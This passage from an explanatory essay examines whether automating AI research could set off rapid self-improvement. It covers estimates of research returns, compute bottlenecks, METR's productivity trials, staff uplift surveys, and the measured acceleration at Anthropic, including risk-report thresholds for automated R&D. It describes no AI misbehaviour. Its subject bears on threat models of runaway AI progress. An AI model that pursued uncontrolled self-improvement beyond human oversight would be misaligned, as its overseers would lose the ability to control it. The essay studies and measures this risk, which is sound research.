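The 83% threshold comes from an equation that lets more work by software make up for a shortage of human work, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. If the remaining human tasks limited overall progress, the threshold would be closer to 100%. We also can't infer f from the share of code that AI writes, since research includes choosing and interpreting experiments, so measured uplift is a better guide.

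### Estimates of the returns to research

Most published estimates of r come from Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Forethought collects their central estimates and adds a rougher one for algorithms in general by dividing 28% annual progress by 7% annual growth in effort.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
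| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Five of the six estimates are above 1, but they are imprecise. The range for computer vision, which has the best data, is 0.8 to 2.4. None of the estimates comes from a field where machines did most of the research, so applying them to self-improving AI requires further assumptions.

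Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes these assumptions one at a time, starting from computer vision:

| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
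| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1. This is a reasonable way to organize the uncertainty, but the result depends heavily on judgment. For instance, the adjustment for capability doubles r based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that adjustment, the estimate would be about 0.6, and self-improvement would slow down. So the sceptics could be right about the outcome, even though the commercial record doesn't show that they are.

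An r just above 1 also gives a fairly mild acceleration. Forethought's central values correspond to a = 0.3 and b = 0.25, so at first each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the early gain comes from the arrival of huge numbers of AI researchers, which Forethought expects to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

Because of this one-time jump, software could improve quickly even if self-improvement fizzles out. In the earlier Forethought report's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold within a year. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that self-improvement would slow down, yet badly underestimate how much AI would change first.

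Forethought combines all its estimates to give about a 60% chance that fully automated research would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures assume that computation stays constant after automation, which is cautious because extra hardware would speed up progress further.

### Whether research needs more computation

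The strongest doubts about these estimates concern computation. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing today's hardware would each have very little computation. In the past, research effort and computation grew together, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the hardware.

Forethought's model accounts for this problem by giving thinking and computation equal weight in research, which halves a. This assumption matters because r is close to 1. If thinking had a weight of 40% instead of 50%, a would fall from 0.3 to 0.24 and r from 1.2 to 0.96.

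Some evidence suggests that researchers can manage with less computation. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that having a tenth as much would slow them down by 40%. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. Better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed amount of hardware can run more of them. However, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good on small models but fail on large ones. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could continue beyond a tenfold improvement if the amount of hardware stayed constant.

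The largest training runs also last for months, and progress couldn't double every few days if every new generation needed a run that long. Developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion but probably not prevent it.

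A newer objection is that some innovations improve efficiency more at larger scales. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computation. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

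If this is right, much of the measured progress in software came from applying a few old ideas to ever larger training runs. That source of progress would disappear if hardware stayed constant. If it produced half of the measured gains in computer vision, the starting estimate of r would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, before any of Forethought's adjustments.

The evidence for this is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP in their experiments, so the figure for 10²³ FLOP is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Much recent progress may also have come from better training data, which depends less clearly on scale. In one early example, developers trained a small language model to imitate a larger one, and it kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with only 3% as much computation, not counting what the larger model had used. That is a large gain for the small model,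 but it doesn't show how to improve the best model.

Faster software progress also raises estimates of r. Some calculations assumed that language models became three times as efficient each year. If they actually became ten times as efficient with the same research effort, r would be about twice as high. One writer for Epoch AI weighs this against the importance of scale and concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had thought. He gives about a 15% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year once AI research is automated. Forethought gives higher figures, about 60% for three orders of magnitude and 20% for ten.

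### Thorstad's diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the idea of an intelligence explosion, partly because good ideas get harder to find. Allen and Greaves made much the same point before him. In the model, this point means that b is greater than zero. Everyone in this debate accepts that, but they disagree about whether b is greater than a.

Computer chips show that a field can have strongly diminishing returns and still have an r far above 1. Improving chips has required more and more research, yet Davidson estimated that the price of computation halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. Even if those figures are somewhat too high, r would still be far above 1.

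Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. This is a better objection, because doubling the efficiency of AI may not double the value of its research. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in ratings means exponential growth in those odds. Nobody knows which scale best represents the ability to do AI research, and Forethought was guessing at this when it doubled r to account for capability.

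Returns must also fall eventually, since no software can do unlimited work on fixed hardware. Forethought guesses that the limit on software efficiency is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the level of the first AI that can fully automate AI research, and assumes that r declines steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after about a sixth of that distance. Progress would accelerate until software was roughly 70 times as efficient, and then begin to slow.

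## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

A more direct way to study self-improvement is to measure how much today's AI helps the people who build it. Studies since 2025 have found effects ranging from a 19% slowdown on individual tasks to a doubling of one company's overall pace. AI improved a lot between the first and last of these studies, but they also measured different things.

### A randomized trial with experienced developers

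*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR with 16 developers. The developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience on them. They listed 246 real tasks that their projects needed, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting a task in two.

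Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed they had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning a 38% cut.

The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They misjudged AI's effect rather than time in general, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times.

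The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI might have helped a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes keeping tasks out of the study if they felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, or if they were large and open-ended. The same developer thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

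### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

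For example, suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for a third of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. A fair sample of tasks would show a saving of 17%, but if the developer withholds from the trial half of the tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving falls to 10%. This kind of trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, so it gets harder to run as AI gets better.

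Records of people's normal work avoid that problem but have no comparison group. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its own staff and used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each completed task. The seven appeared to be between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on work they did with AI. METR treats this as a rough upper limit on their real gain, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample of one staff member's work, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time.

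Epoch AI used a similar method on 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken one engineer at least 24 hours without AI. The share was 2% a year earlier, though that was only two days out of 101, and 1% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats the time estimates as upper limits on the time saved.

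### What company staff report

Heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported a median uplift of about 2x and a mean above 3x. These figures come from one of the company's system cards (documents published with new models), as cited in a discussion in *wunan's shortform*. Some participants doubted them because the developers in METR's trial had misjudged their own speed.

The surveys were also small, with fewer than 20 respondents each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the use of one such survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

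METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and distinguished speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of ten, but the project may hardly need a dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

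The AI Futures Project noted in August 2026 that the uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The group assumed that staff exaggerate, and Kokotajlo put the real coding uplift at about 2. But the group argued that the growth rate is still informative unless the exaggeration has also been growing.

The doubling time of the real gain depends on how staff exaggerate. In the surveys, the reported gain (uplift minus one) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about three and a half doublings. If staff always report twice their real gain, the real gain doubled just as often. But if they overestimate their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in the 2025 trial did, their real speed with AI rose from 0.84 to 2.7 times their speed without it. AI would then have gone from slowing them down to speeding them up, and a gain that starts below zero has no doubling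 time.

### Code and agents as measures

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 90% of its merged code. This figure is easier to verify than a survey answer, but it is a weaker measure of speed. Compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades, and programmers still had a lot of work to do. The share also varies widely. In early 2026, when Claude was already popular with programmers, its coding agent wrote only about 4% of the changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

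Counting the hours that AI agents work has the same weakness. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person had risen, including among the same employees over time. But human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced.

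Measuring how much of the research AI does would be more useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating AI's share of the research assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already does.

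### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it three times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the total is

0.60 + 0.40/3 = 0.73

of the original time, and research goes 1/0.73 = 1.36 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would only go 1.67 times as fast.

Waiting for computation lowers the speedup further. If a project needs 100 days of work plus 50 days of waiting for models to train, AI cuts the total from 150 days to 123, a speedup of 1.22. New ways of working could raise the speedup. If AI also makes the other 60% of the work 1.5 times as fast, the working time falls to 53% of the original, a speedup of about 1.9 before counting the waiting. Researchers can also work on another project while an experiment runs, or write more elaborate code to get the same answer from a smaller experiment.

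The estimate also depends on whether the share of time spent coding comes from before or after people started using AI. METR's transcript study gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, four times as fast as without it, and four hours in meetings. Those eight hours of work would have taken 20 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5. But if the researcher split the day evenly before AI and still wants the same mix of code and meetings, the formula above gives only 1.6. The higher figure counts all the extra code as the hours it would have taken without AI, although the researcher may have written much of it only because AI made it quick to write. The real gain is probably between the two.

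### Agents on research tasks

Whether AI can speed up the rest of the work depends on how well it does research tasks without help. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much.

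In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), which separates inputs, such as the use of agents, from outputs, such as experiments. According to Udinmwen (2026), who describes the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. Some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 worth of computation a day.

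The time saved by an agent with a 46% success rate depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and they do it themselves whenever the agent fails. If checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, the average time falls to 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, slightly longer than working alone. Time spent checking may have slowed the developers in the 2025 trial in a similar way.

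AI does worse on research that has no clear right answer. When models tried to design new tests of AI, for example, METR's staff found none of the attempts useful. A likely reason, given in Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning works less well when success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Success in choosing a research direction is both.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids these steps by measuring whether the company's models are improving faster, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models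 gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR added that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be interpreted in more than one way.

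dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the public scores also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A new kind of model could cause such a jump without any help from AI in the research. Mowshowitz replies to a stronger version of this idea, in which there was only a jump, by noting that the unreleased models in METR's data kept improving at the faster pace.

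Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training computation. If each normally supplies half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the computation for experiments is fixed, labor has to be 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of values, allows for ideas getting harder to find, and arrives at about 10. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report.

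Leaving out the last adjustment, the same reasoning gives

pace of progress = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(labor uplift),

which makes it possible to compare the other estimates. For METR's two figures, the table counts only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research.

| Estimate | Labor uplift | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo in August (coding 2 times as fast), if coding is 40% of the work | 1.25 | 1.06 |
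| Greenblatt in mid-2026, for all AI research labor | 1.7 | 1.15 |
| METR, including other companies' models | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| METR's main figure | 6 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff's informal reports | 12 | 2.2 |

These estimates can't all be right about the same company at about the same time. A fairly small difference in pace implies a very large difference in labor uplift, so METR's result is much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that researchers became ten times as productive. The match with the staff's own estimate adds little support, because such estimates have been very wrong before. Still, the August estimates now look too low, unless something other than AI caused most of the acceleration.

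A company's public statements can be more cautious than its private views. In an August document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the real figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-July.

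### An ordinary tool or a distinct case

AI is a distinct case, unlike compilers and other earlier programming tools, to the extent that better models speed up the work of making still better ones. By that standard, the evidence is mixed:

| Result | Which view it favors | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown in the 2025 trial | Ordinary tool, and a poor one for those developers | Within months, since models have improved enormously |
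| Small gains in the follow-up | Ordinary tool | Within months, and the gains were probably too low to begin with |
| Developers misjudging their own speed | Neither | Slowly, because it is a fact about people |
| Human attention limiting what agents can do | Ordinary tool | When agents can reliably check each other's work |
| No useful AI-designed tests | Ordinary tool | Possibly with the next model |
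| Doubled pace at Anthropic | Distinct case | Within a year, as new models confirm or weaken it |

Most of the results that favor comparing AI to an ordinary tool are older or describe what AI can't do yet. The last result is the most relevant to self-improvement, but it comes from one company, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace of progress without more computation rules out the common objection that a shortage of computing power for experiments prevents faster labor from making much difference. The shortage could still become serious later, and he thinks that was always the more plausible version of the objection. A doubled pace also doesn't show that AI does enough of the research for progress to keep accelerating without help from people.

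The next few models should help settle how much of the acceleration came from AI. If AI caused most of it, better models should raise the pace again. If most of it came from a one-time change, the pace should level off or fall back, even as AI writes more of the code.
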